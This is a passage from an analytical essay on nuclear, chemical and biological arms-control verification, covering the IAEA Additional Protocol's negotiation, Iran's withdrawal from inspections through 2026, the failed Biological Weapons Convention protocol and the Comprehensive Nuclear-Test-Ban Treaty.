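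Because of this borrowing, the Additional Protocol is weaker evidence than it might seem that negotiators can write good inspection rights long after a ban takes effect. The nuclear negotiators modeled some of these rights on the chemical convention, which governments had agreed on before its ban took effect, and without it they might have settled for less. The chemical negotiators had in turn learned from nuclear safeguards, so the two cases are not independent tests of which order works better.

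### Programme 93+2

In December 1993 the Board gave the IAEA's staff about two years to turn the ideas into proposals, in an effort called Programme 93+2. A programme manager, six task officers and some lawyers and diplomats studied costs, tested new techniques and worked out which measures needed new consent from states.

Environmental sampling was the most useful of the new techniques. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth or collect soil, water or plants, and a laboratory searches the sample for particles of uranium or plutonium. The laboratory can measure the isotopes in a single particle, so a trace of highly enriched uranium in a building that supposedly handles only natural uranium would be hard to explain. The IAEA had used the method first in Iraq and then in North Korea, and field trials for the programme took place in 12 countries.

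Sampling was fairly easy to justify legally, because INFCIRC/153 lets inspectors use "other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible", and a cloth wipe fits that description. In 1995 the Board took note of Blix's plan to take samples. The decision gave inspectors a much better tool, but they could use it only where they already had access.

In a paper of May 1995 the staff divided their proposals into those they could carry out under existing agreements and those that needed new authority. Rosenthal and colleagues reproduce a fuller version from 1996, and these are some of its main entries:

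| | Possible under existing agreements | Needed new authority |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear plants | Design information from the decision to build | None |
| Research on the nuclear fuel cycle | Work that uses nuclear material | Work that does not |
| Uranium mines | None | Location, status and output |
| Makers of nuclear equipment | None | Identity, location and output |
| Environmental samples | Wherever inspectors already had access | Other places |
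| Access at a nuclear site | Strategic points, including unannounced visits | Most other places on the site |
| Monitoring equipment that sends data to the IAEA | Allowed | None |

The lawyers disagreed about which measures the existing agreements already allowed. At the Board meeting in March 1995, Spain argued that the agreements were meant to stop states from diverting nuclear material, so the Board might be able to adopt all the measures by declaring how it interpreted them. Egypt wanted a restrictive reading. France, for the European Union, and Sudan, for the developing countries, said that measures beyond the agreements needed further legal arrangements, and France wanted each state's explicit consent. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in the second volume of *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, record that the IAEA's own staff were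 also cautious, saying that the IAEA could not interpret the agreements alone and needed something more stable than voluntary permission, which a state could withdraw.

Laura Rockwood, then a lawyer at the IAEA, became the principal author of the model protocol. She later wrote with Mayhew and colleagues that safeguards had focused on declared material "as a practical matter" and that the protocol "codified" procedures for wider access. This wording suggests that the IAEA already had much of the authority and mainly lacked procedures for using it, although they also wrote that the IAEA's legal authority needed enhancing. A legal blogger who has debated Rockwood on this point disagrees. In Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), the blogger recommends the history by Rosenthal and colleagues because it describes what the different parties said, while some other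 histories give only one party's opinion.

That history partly supports each side. In March 1995 the Board agreed that safeguards should check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, which supports Rockwood's view of the IAEA's job. But the staff concluded that they had to ask for particular powers to do that job, such as the right to enter a factory that held no nuclear material.

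In June 1996, after two days of debate, the Board gave a draft protocol to a committee open to all IAEA members. The United States thought the issues had been studied long enough and would have preferred to adopt the draft as it stood. The committee began work in July and finished in April 1997, nearly six years after Iraq admitted to its programme.

### What a state must declare

The Board published the result as INFCIRC/540, the Model Additional Protocol. Article 2 greatly widens what a state must tell the IAEA. Its declaration has to cover, among other things:

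- fuel-cycle research that the government funds, authorises or controls, even if it uses no nuclear material;
- every building on the site of a nuclear facility and what it is for, with a map;
- companies that carry out any of 15 specialised activities, such as assembling gas centrifuges or the kind of electromagnetic separators that Iraq had built;
- uranium mines and ore-processing plants, with their output;
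- large stocks of uranium that is not yet pure enough for the ordinary accounting rules;
- exports of specialised nuclear equipment;
- general plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years.

The state must submit its first declaration within 180 days of the protocol taking effect. After that, it updates most of the declaration every May and reports exports every three months. The state need only make "every reasonable effort" to find out about private research on enrichment and reprocessing that the government neither funds nor controls.

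These declarations give the IAEA information it can cross-check. If one country reports selling centrifuge parts to another, the IAEA can ask the buyer to confirm the purchase and then check whether the buyer has declared a plant that would need them. A state can still lie, but it has to keep many more statements consistent with each other and with what its suppliers report.

Governments removed a good deal from the protocol before it was agreed. An early draft included questions about activities at commercial, industrial and military sites near nuclear facilities, but the staff dropped them within three months. The United States wanted reports on dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses, but the final lists contain none related to the fuel cycle or to building a weapon. Importers do not have to report purchases unless the IAEA asks them to confirm one. Brazil showed why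 governments were nervous when it pointed out that a single Brazilian installation bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies. If every supplier named in a declaration was open to inspection, inspectors could visit all of those companies.

The Board gained one power to update the protocol without asking each state to sign again. Under Article 16, it can amend the lists of specialised activities and equipment on the advice of an expert group open to all members, and a change takes effect four months later. The European Union had wanted any addition to the equipment list to require a specific amendment to the protocol.

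### Where inspectors may go

Complementary access is the IAEA's right under an Additional Protocol to visit places beyond those covered by routine inspection. Articles 4 and 5 attach different conditions to different places:

| Place | When the IAEA may ask for access | If the state cannot provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of a nuclear site; declared mines, uranium stocks and some nuclear waste | Selectively, without a particular suspicion | The protocol offers no substitute for access |
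| Declared research and equipment makers that use no nuclear material | To resolve a question about the declaration or an inconsistency in it | The state must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
| Anywhere else in the country | For the same reasons, and at first only to take environmental samples | The state must make every reasonable effort to offer a neighbouring place or other means |

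Inspectors' right of access is strongest on nuclear sites, where they can now ask to see any building without saying that anything is wrong. Iraq had hidden laboratories on such sites, next to the buildings that inspectors visited.

The state draws the boundary of the site, although the protocol defines what the site must include. In South Africa, an abandoned nuclear test facility just outside the security fence at Pelindaba was one of the places that made inspectors suspect an undisclosed weapons programme. Under an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can ask the state what happens at such a place if it might be connected with the site, but the agency has a weaker right to enter than it would have inside the fence.

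Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice. If they are already on a nuclear site for a routine inspection or to check its design, they can ask to see another part of it on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The IAEA's staff had proposed no notice in that situation, while the European Union had asked for 24 hours in every case. Two hours is enough time to lock away documents, but probably not to dismantle a laboratory and clean it so well that a swipe sample would detect nothing.

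Some of the other conditions give a state more warning than these numbers suggest. If the IAEA finds an inconsistency, it must let the state explain before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The request must be in writing and give reasons. Visits take place during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and state officials may accompany the inspectors as long as they do not delay them.

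Under Article 7, a state can ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety and security requirements, or to keep inspectors from learning things that would help someone else build a bomb. The article does not mention military secrecy, whereas the chemical convention expressly lets a state protect its national security. The arrangements must still allow the IAEA to do what is necessary to give credible assurance that the site contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. As with chemical inspections, nobody at the site can settle a dispute about where that limit lies.

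Article 9 covers wide-area sampling, in which the IAEA would collect air, water or soil at many points across a region to look for traces from a plant whose location it does not know. This could help with the hardest part of the completeness problem, but Britain, among others, had doubted that sampling at long range was accurate enough. The negotiators included the right in the text, but the IAEA cannot use it until the Board has approved both the technique and the procedures, and it must also consult the state concerned. Like the chemical convention's list of approved equipment, the right depends on a second agreement that states have less reason to reach quickly.

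Even with an Additional Protocol in force, inspectors have much less freedom than the IAEA's 1957 statute seemed to allow. States do not have to declare weapon design work that involves no nuclear material and falls outside the listed activities. The IAEA may not "mechanistically or systematically" check everything in a declaration. The protocol lists what inspectors may do in each kind of place, and does not include interviewing staff, which chemical weapons inspectors have the right to do.

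### Complementary access and challenge inspections

Set beside a chemical challenge inspection, complementary access is quicker and easier to start but covers less ground:

| | Complementary access | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Nuclear sites and other declared places; elsewhere mainly for samples | Any place under the state's jurisdiction or control |
| Notice | 24 hours before access, or two hours on a site where inspectors are already at work | At least 12 hours before arrival in the country, then up to 108 hours before entry to an undeclared site |
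| Who starts it | The IAEA | Another member state |
| Reason needed | None on a nuclear site; elsewhere a question or inconsistency | A concern about a possible violation |
| Lawful refusal | None on a nuclear site; substitutes allowed at many other places | None, but managed access can limit what inspectors see |

The most important practical difference is probably who starts the visit. A government that requests a challenge inspection is making an accusation, whereas an IAEA inspector who asks to see another building is doing ordinary work, and the request needs no Board vote. Gualtieri and colleagues had already noted in 1995 that extra IAEA visits need not imply wrongdoing and might better suit the tense politics of nuclear inspections.

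The weakness shows at places the state has not declared. Suppose the IAEA hears that a workshop 30 kilometres from the nearest nuclear site is secretly making centrifuge rotors. It can ask the state for an explanation, give 24 hours' notice and send inspectors to take samples. But a workshop that has never handled uranium will have no uranium particles in it. The inspectors may look around only if the samples fail to resolve the question, and laboratory results can take weeks. By then the owner could have moved the machines. A challenge inspection of the same workshop might start several days later than the first sampling visit, but the team could examine the equipment as soon as it got in and would have up to 84 hours.

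The IAEA could also request a special inspection of the workshop, since the protocol kept that power. The protocol would add little in a state as defiant as North Korea. It should help more with states that are hiding something but still want to appear cooperative. The IAEA can now make many small requests that are awkward for them to refuse, long before it has enough evidence to ask its Board for a special inspection.

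### Why states could decline and what persuaded them to agree

The protocol had to be voluntary because the NPT requires only that non-nuclear-weapon states conclude a safeguards agreement, and by the 1990s those with significant nuclear industries already had one. The Board could approve a better model, but each state had to decide whether to sign it.

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement can reject the Model Additional Protocol, but it cannot accept only the parts it likes. According to the model's foreword, such a state's protocol "shall contain all of the measures" in the model. If the state accepts, it must therefore allow inspectors' visits at two hours' notice as well as the easier visa rules.

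States with large civilian industries had the most to lose, as in 1970, and much of the bargaining was about limiting the protocol's burden on them. They obtained short equipment lists, managed access and the "every reasonable effort" clauses. Rosenthal and colleagues trace those clauses to worries about constitutional rights and private property, since many governments had no legal power to send foreign inspectors into a private company's workshop. Some experts in SAGSI also hoped that better detection of secret plants would allow fewer routine inspections of declared ones.

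Germany was reluctant for a long time. The researcher Oliver Meier, cited by Rosenthal and colleagues, says it took a personal call from President Clinton to Chancellor Kohl to change the German position. Developing countries feared that stronger safeguards would take money from the IAEA's budget for technical aid, and several asked for assurances that this would not happen.

When the Board discussed the draft in June 1996, 28 of the 32 governments that spoke called for equal treatment. Non-nuclear-weapon states resented taking on new inspections that the five nuclear-weapon states and countries outside the NPT did not have to accept. The nuclear-weapon states could not offer real equality, because they were allowed to have the weapons that the inspectors were looking for, but they agreed to accept some of the measures. Rosenthal and colleagues believe that the committee could not have reached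 agreement without this concession. The United States accepted all the measures, with an exemption for national security, while China and Russia accepted only those concerning their links with non-nuclear-weapon states. India and Pakistan rejected any extension of the measures to countries with agreements like theirs.

Rosenthal and colleagues, who wrote their history at US government laboratories, perhaps unsurprisingly put American leadership first among the reasons for success. But they also list circumstances that nobody had planned. Iraq had just lost a war and could not influence the talks, North Korea kept attention on the danger, and South Africa, China and France had recently joined the NPT. The negotiators needed both a serious failure of the old system and an unusually favourable period in world politics to get these rights, and a determined state could still decline them.

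To reduce the unfairness, Brazil had suggested that no protocol take effect until 50 or 60 states had concluded one. The final text has no such threshold. Each protocol takes effect separately, so the first states to sign accepted the new inspections without knowing how many others would follow.

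## Who accepted the added nuclear rights, and how Iran ended them

Few states followed quickly. Australia brought the first Additional Protocol into force in December 1997, and only ten more states had done the same by the end of 2000. The pace then picked up for a decade before slowing again, as the dates in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* show:

| End of year | States with a protocol in force | Increase since the previous row |
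|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 11 | |
| 2005 | 59 | 48 |
| 2010 | 102 | 43 |
| 2015 | 125 | 23 |
| 2020 | 136 | 11 |
| 2024 | 143 | 7 |

The early figures are slightly low because the IAEA dates some countries' protocols from the day they joined the European Union's collective protocol. Even governments that had pushed for the protocol took years to bring it into force. Fourteen EU members signed in September 1998, but their protocols took effect only on 30 April 2004. The United States signed in June 1998, and its protocol took effect in January 2009.

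On 30 June 2025, 191 states had a safeguards agreement in force, of which 144 also had a protocol and 47 did not, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Guinea and Somalia have since brought both into force, so the totals are now 193 and 146. In a statement to the IAEA's June Board meeting, the Japanese diplomat Shimizu (2026) put the number of states with a protocol at 140. That figure covers only states with comprehensive agreements, so it excludes India and the five nuclear-weapon states.

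The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* listed only four states that had neither a safeguards agreement nor an additional protocol at the end of 2024: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan. Only Equatorial Guinea and South Sudan still have neither, and the IAEA's Board has approved an agreement for Equatorial Guinea.

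### What states gain by accepting

Some states accept a protocol because a supplier demands it in return for nuclear cooperation, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, points out. Others want a stronger conclusion from the IAEA. If a state has only a comprehensive agreement, the agency will say at most that declared nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. If the state also has a protocol, the agency can, after a long evaluation, reach the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use. It reached that conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating another 63, according to the European Union.

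The broader conclusion also lets the IAEA cut routine inspections, as some of its advisers had hoped in the 1990s. The agency does this through integrated safeguards, a combination of measures tailored to each country. It applied them in 71 of the 75 states that had the broader conclusion for 2024, according to figures from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency.

Complementary access is part of the IAEA's ordinary planning. Its analysts identify the routes a country could use to obtain material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. Routes that would take two years or less get more checks than those that would take five. Where a step could happen at a secret site, the agency relies on complementary access and on information it can study at headquarters. It carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications and collected nearly 1,000 samples in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA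 safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). But the 3,000 also include routine inspections and design checks, so we can't tell from that figure how often inspectors used complementary access.

### The holdouts

Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Venezuela have comprehensive safeguards agreements but had not signed an additional protocol by the end of 2024. Another 12 states had signed one but not brought it into force, including Belarus, Malaysia and Tunisia, which signed in 2005.

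Brazil matters most because it enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. It opposes making a voluntary measure the standard for IAEA safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website. In its 2008 defence strategy, it also rejected further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Argentina shares a safeguards agreement and a joint inspectorate with Brazil, so accepting the added rights without Brazil would be awkward. Egypt refuses new obligations as long as Israel stays outside the NPT.

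Nuclear-armed states do accept less inspection than other states, as some have complained. All five nuclear-weapon states have protocols, but these supplement voluntary agreements that let each government keep facilities out of safeguards. The IAEA's conclusions for 2024 covered 10 selected facilities across the five states, according to JAEA. Brazil, by contrast, must put all its nuclear material under safeguards. India's protocol, in force since 2014, contains only a few of the model protocol's measures.

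This inequality gives Brazil the same complaint about costs and industrial secrets that West Germany had in 1970, though it does not make the protocol less useful there. It also gives Brazil a reason to withhold its consent as leverage for disarmament. South Africa, which gave up its nuclear weapons and has had a protocol since 2002, wants every state to join but still regards the protocol as voluntary.

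The European Union and Japan call a comprehensive agreement combined with a protocol the current verification standard. Brazil objects to the word "standard" because a state that declined the protocol would appear to fall short of the NPT even if it had met every legal obligation. An unadopted draft from the treaty's 2022 review conference was worded to satisfy both sides. It called joining a protocol "the sovereign decision of any State" and added that a protocol becomes a legal obligation once in force.

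European governments brought a joint paper on strengthening safeguards to the next review conference, in New York in April and May 2026. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document. The modest draft would have reaffirmed commitments from 1995, 2000 and 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failure mainly to a disputed paragraph about Iran's violations. The protocol's status therefore did not change. The last text on it that all members accepted dates from 2010 and only encourages states to conclude a protocol.

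### Iran's first trial of the protocol

Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect on 15 May 1974. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran had not yet accepted modified Code 3.1, which requires states to report a new nuclear plant when they decide to build it. Under the old rule, Iran could argue that its report was not yet due because no nuclear material had arrived. Iran accepted the new rule in February 2003.

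That October, Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and accept an Additional Protocol. Iran signed it on 18 December 2003 and agreed to apply it provisionally, without waiting for parliament to ratify it. This lasted until February 2006, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The IAEA's Board had just reported Iran to the UN Security Council for concealing nuclear work, and Iran responded by ending the wider inspections. Parliament had not ratified the protocol, so Iran could stop without breaking an agreement that was in force.

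### The dispute over Code 3.1

The Security Council tightened its sanctions on Iran on 24 March 2007. Five days later, Iran told the IAEA that it was suspending modified Code 3.1 and returning to the old rule, because its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA replied that under Article 39 of the safeguards agreement, both sides must agree to any change in the Subsidiary Arrangements, which contain the code. It added that the agreement had no procedure for suspending provisions of those arrangements.

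The IAEA had the better argument. Iran had accepted the new rule in writing and followed it for four years, and a state cannot normally use its own procedures to escape an international commitment. The Board had only called upon states to adopt the rule, so Iran could have declined it in 2003, but this did not give Iran the right to withdraw in 2007 without the IAEA's agreement. The requirement for both sides' consent, which helped the IAEA here, has also made the old small quantities protocols slow to replace.

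The IAEA won the legal argument but got no information as a result. In September 2009 Iran disclosed a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, after Western intelligence services had discovered it. The IAEA considered the disclosure far too late, while Iran maintained that it was early under the old rule.

### The protocol under the 2015 nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran began applying the Additional Protocol provisionally again on 16 January 2016, and returned to modified Code 3.1. It was supposed to seek ratification of the protocol by late 2023. The deal also let the IAEA monitor workshops that made centrifuge parts, which the protocol alone would not have allowed.

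The negotiators also set a 24-day limit for disputes over access to undeclared places. Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to settle a dispute. If they failed, a commission of the deal's members had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran then had three days to comply. Decisions needed five of the commission's eight votes, so the United States, the three European governments and the European Union could together outvote Iran, China and Russia. The Additional Protocol has no such limit, but governments obtained one here because Iran badly wanted something in return.

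On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the deal, according to a timeline from ABC 17 News, an American television station. His administration argued that the deal gave Iran too much and lacked adequate means of inspection. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) uses this history to warn that an agreement on advanced AI would also be vulnerable if a major power changed its mind.

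Iran started exceeding the deal's limits in 2019 but kept applying the protocol, and inspectors made their most important use of it then. They took samples at three undeclared places, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, and found man-made uranium particles at all of them, according to the IAEA. Routine inspection rights would not have let them visit any of the three. Iran kept them out of two of the sites for months in 2020 and let them in only after the Board passed a resolution. The case is strong evidence that a right added late, even one a state applies voluntarily, can let inspectors find what the state left out of its declaration.

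In December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law ordering the government to end the voluntary arrangement unless sanctions were eased. On 15 February 2021 Iran gave the IAEA eight days' notice, and on 23 February it stopped applying both the protocol and modified Code 3.1. Since then the agency has received no updated protocol declarations, made no complementary access visits in Iran, and been unable to count the centrifuges Iran makes.

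### From the 2025 strikes to a second war

Routine inspections continued for another four years under the 1974 agreement. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran had violated that agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several places. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its work when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

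Shortly before the strikes, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June but had to cancel. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). If Iran had followed modified Code 3.1, the IAEA would have had design information about the plant much earlier.

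On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The agency replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. On 9 September the two sides nevertheless signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the strikes had not hit. On 20 November the Board asked for detailed reports on Iran's uranium stockpile, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. Iran continued to admit inspectors to undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones.

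The missing uranium is the most urgent problem. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. It contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten weapons at the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms each, if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. In February 2026 the IAEA saw from satellite images that there was regular traffic at a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of this uranium. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran answered that the site had been attacked.

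The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its inspections for a second time. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location. Since the new war began, the agency has inspected only the Bushehr power plant, in June and September. Inspectors have therefore lost access even to undamaged sites they were visiting before the war.

### The argument in November 2026

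Iran does not claim to have left the safeguards agreement. In letters described in an IAEA report of 13 November, it promised to resume full implementation when legal and practical conditions allowed. It said talks about inspections could not proceed while President Trump threatened further attacks on its nuclear facilities. Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, reported in *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) that in September Iran had called normal inspections under such conditions "irrational". Iran also worries that inspectors' findings will leak, and cited an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme.

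The Board had already referred Iran to the Security Council in September, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. When it met again on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They said no technical reason prevented inspectors from reaching the bombed facilities, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

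Najafi has a point about how the disruption started. Until 13 June 2025 inspectors were still visiting Iran's declared enrichment plants, and the IAEA has repeatedly said that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities. The fear of leaks about the uranium is also reasonable. If Iran has moved it, an accurate inspection report would give two hostile air forces a new target, and one of the attackers sits on the Board that receives the IAEA's reports.

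The same fear is a poor reason for closing the bombed sites, since the attackers already know where they are. It also hardly explains why Iran keeps inspectors out of undamaged research reactors that it opened to them in 2025. Moreover, Iran's safeguards agreement is with the IAEA, which took no part in the attacks. The visits to Bushehr show that inspections are physically possible, although that plant runs on low-enriched Russian fuel and Iran reveals little by opening it. In its November report, the IAEA proposed gradual steps towards normal inspections, which seems more realistic than demanding everything at once.

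### Two different losses

Iran chose to drop the added rights in February 2021, in peacetime, to put pressure on other governments. It lost little by doing so. The IAEA says that ending modified Code 3.1 was contrary to Iran's safeguards agreement, but that ending the protocol was contrary only to resolutions of the Security Council and the Board. Iran ended both on the same day, so modified Code 3.1, a binding rule it had accepted late, lasted no longer than the protocol, which it had applied voluntarily.

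Access under the 1974 agreement lasted much longer. It continued through years of sanctions, the collapse of the nuclear deal and the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists, and broke down only when other states bombed the sites inspectors were visiting. Part of the reason is probably that ending routine inspections in 2021 would have put Iran in open breach of its main nuclear obligation, whereas it could stop applying an unratified protocol and still say it was honouring the NPT.

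If the protocol's terms had been part of Iran's original agreement, Iran would have faced those more serious consequences for ending complementary access. It might then have allowed the visits until 2025, in which case the IAEA would have known more about its centrifuges and its new plant when the bombing began. Events since then suggest that early agreement has limits, because the IAEA's binding right did not get inspectors into Iran's bombed sites. The OPCW's binding rights also did not make Assad's Syria reveal its weapons. The IAEA's right did preserve an obligation that Iran still acknowledges, and it gave the Board legal grounds for going to the Security Council.

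An attack by other states is also an unusually harsh test of inspection rights. No inspection clause was written to keep a government cooperating while its nuclear plants were being bombed, and the chemical convention has never been tested in this way. Iran could still end the obligation altogether by leaving the NPT, because the safeguards agreement applies only while Iran is a member.

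## Why some treaties gain inspection rights late and others never do

Nuclear safeguards and the chemical convention are only two cases, and each borrowed from the other, so three more treaties help show how much the order of agreement matters. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect without inspections and still has none. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty sets out a complete inspection system but has never taken effect. The 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons is in force, but its drafters did not decide who would verify that a state had dismantled its arsenal.

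### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975. A member that suspects a violation can consult the accused state or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. The Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme while it was a member. When anthrax broke out near one of its weapons facilities in Sverdlovsk in 1979, inspectors had no right to go there, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

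In 1991 the United States blocked proposals to negotiate inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention because it thought no international inspectorate could verify compliance, as Ward (2004) recounts in *The BWC Protocol*. Support grew as governments learned more about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes and saw the Chemical Weapons Convention completed. The Clinton administration still doubted that inspectors could verify compliance, but thought a protocol might deter violations. In September 1994 the convention's members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate one by consensus. The draft relied on declarations, visits to randomly chosen sites and investigations of suspected violations. Its supporters wanted to make any government considering a violation less confident that it could keep it secret, though they did not expect inspectors to find every hidden weapon.

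Russia wanted the protocol to define terms such as "biological weapon" and to limit the amounts of germs that a laboratory could hold without suspicion. Such limits are of little use for bacteria, since a culture that doubles every half hour grows a millionfold in ten hours. Russia also wanted the Security Council alone to authorise investigations. It later proposed a slower procedure that excluded evidence from defectors, which had helped to expose Iraq's nuclear programme. Ward suspected that Russia was protecting its own illegal work.

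Iran, India, Pakistan and China led an effort to loosen export controls. They wanted an expert panel that could overrule a government that refused to sell biological equipment. The government would have had to defend its refusal by showing that the buyer was violating the convention, which could mean revealing intelligence sources. Developing countries also proposed cutting the number of random visits whenever requests for technical help exceeded the plan.

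The United States had a more basic objection. Its officials had concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce complete or accurate information about biological facilities. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, explained why in a speech on 25 July 2001, published in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001). He said that chemical weapons ingredients come from a limited number of plants, which need recognisable equipment to handle toxic and corrosive materials, so an undeclared plant of that kind looks suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands. American officials also feared that visits would expose trade secrets and the country's biodefence research.

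In the two days before Mahley spoke, more than 50 of the roughly 55 governments taking part had backed the chairman's draft as the basis for a final text. An official in Geneva, quoted by Whitehair and Brugger in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, said the United States was the only country that did not support the protocol. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, denied this. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States was again alone in wanting to end the group's mandate at a conference of the members later that year.

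Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway, because Russia, Iran and others would have withheld their consent until they got what they wanted. That is plausible, since a country can back a draft as a basis for decisions without accepting it. But the United States rejected the draft first, so the others never had to decide whether to accept it.

The United States probably found it easier to reject biological inspections in 2001 because the ban on biological weapons was already in force. It could refuse the inspections and still keep the ban, with some damage to its reputation. A government that refused chemical inspections in 1992 risked losing the chemical ban, which had not yet been agreed.

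### Where the biological talks stand

The members did not put verification back on their agenda until 2022, when they created a working group. Compliance and verification is one of seven subjects the group must report on, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). By February 2026 the group had agreed that the members' 2027 review conference should set up another group for further talks on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

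Governments still disagree about what those talks should cover. The United States wanted to confine them to the ban and the duty to destroy weapons, while others wanted to include the convention's promises of peaceful cooperation. Some argued that verification works only if it is legally binding, a phrase the United States questioned in August. Russia and Iran have raised objections in several sessions. By late August the members had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). None of that text commits any member unless they all accept the whole report. The group's final session opened on 7 December 2026 with an appeal for consensus from the UN secretary-general, according to Hürriyet Daily News's *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

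Meanwhile, members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange voluntary annual reports. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* cites a 2025 report that 113 states submitted annual reports and 74 of those states kept theirs from the public. President Trump proposed an AI verification system for the convention in September 2025. Software could compare the annual reports with public records, but it can't give anyone the right to enter a laboratory.

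### The test ban: a complete text that never took effect

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Its text lists 321 monitoring stations, which record vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and the atmosphere, or radioactive material in the air. An international group of scientists had spent two decades developing and testing the ideas behind the system (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026).

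The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires its monitoring system to be ready when the ban takes effect, so the signatories had to start building early. They have finished about nine-tenths of the stations, and the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. This is the best example of verification starting before a ban takes effect. Governments could agree to it fairly easily because seismometers reveal little about a country beyond its earthquakes and explosions.

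On-site inspections under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can't begin until the treaty takes effect, which requires ratification by 44 named states with nuclear power or research reactors. Nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing a complete ban on testing, which Russia denied. The treaty's monitoring stations can't reliably detect the very small explosions at issue, so inspectors might have helped to settle the dispute.

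Even if the treaty were in force, its inspection right would be weaker than the chemical convention's. At least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council would have to vote for an inspection, so 22 abstentions would stop it. Under the chemical convention, abstentions help an inspection to go ahead. The same forum in Geneva negotiated both treaties, four years apart, and wrote inspection rights into both texts. Agreeing on inspection rights before a treaty takes effect therefore doesn't guarantee that inspections will go ahead by default.

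The condition for entry into force hindered the test ban more than the voting rule did. The chemical weapons convention needed ratification by any 65 states, whereas the test ban needs it from 44 specific states, each of which can therefore block it. Some negotiators wanted this condition because they saw little use in a test ban without India, Israel and Pakistan, but the result is that the ban isn't binding on anyone.

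### The 2017 treaty and its missing authority

In July 2017, 122 governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. No nuclear-armed state took part in the talks.

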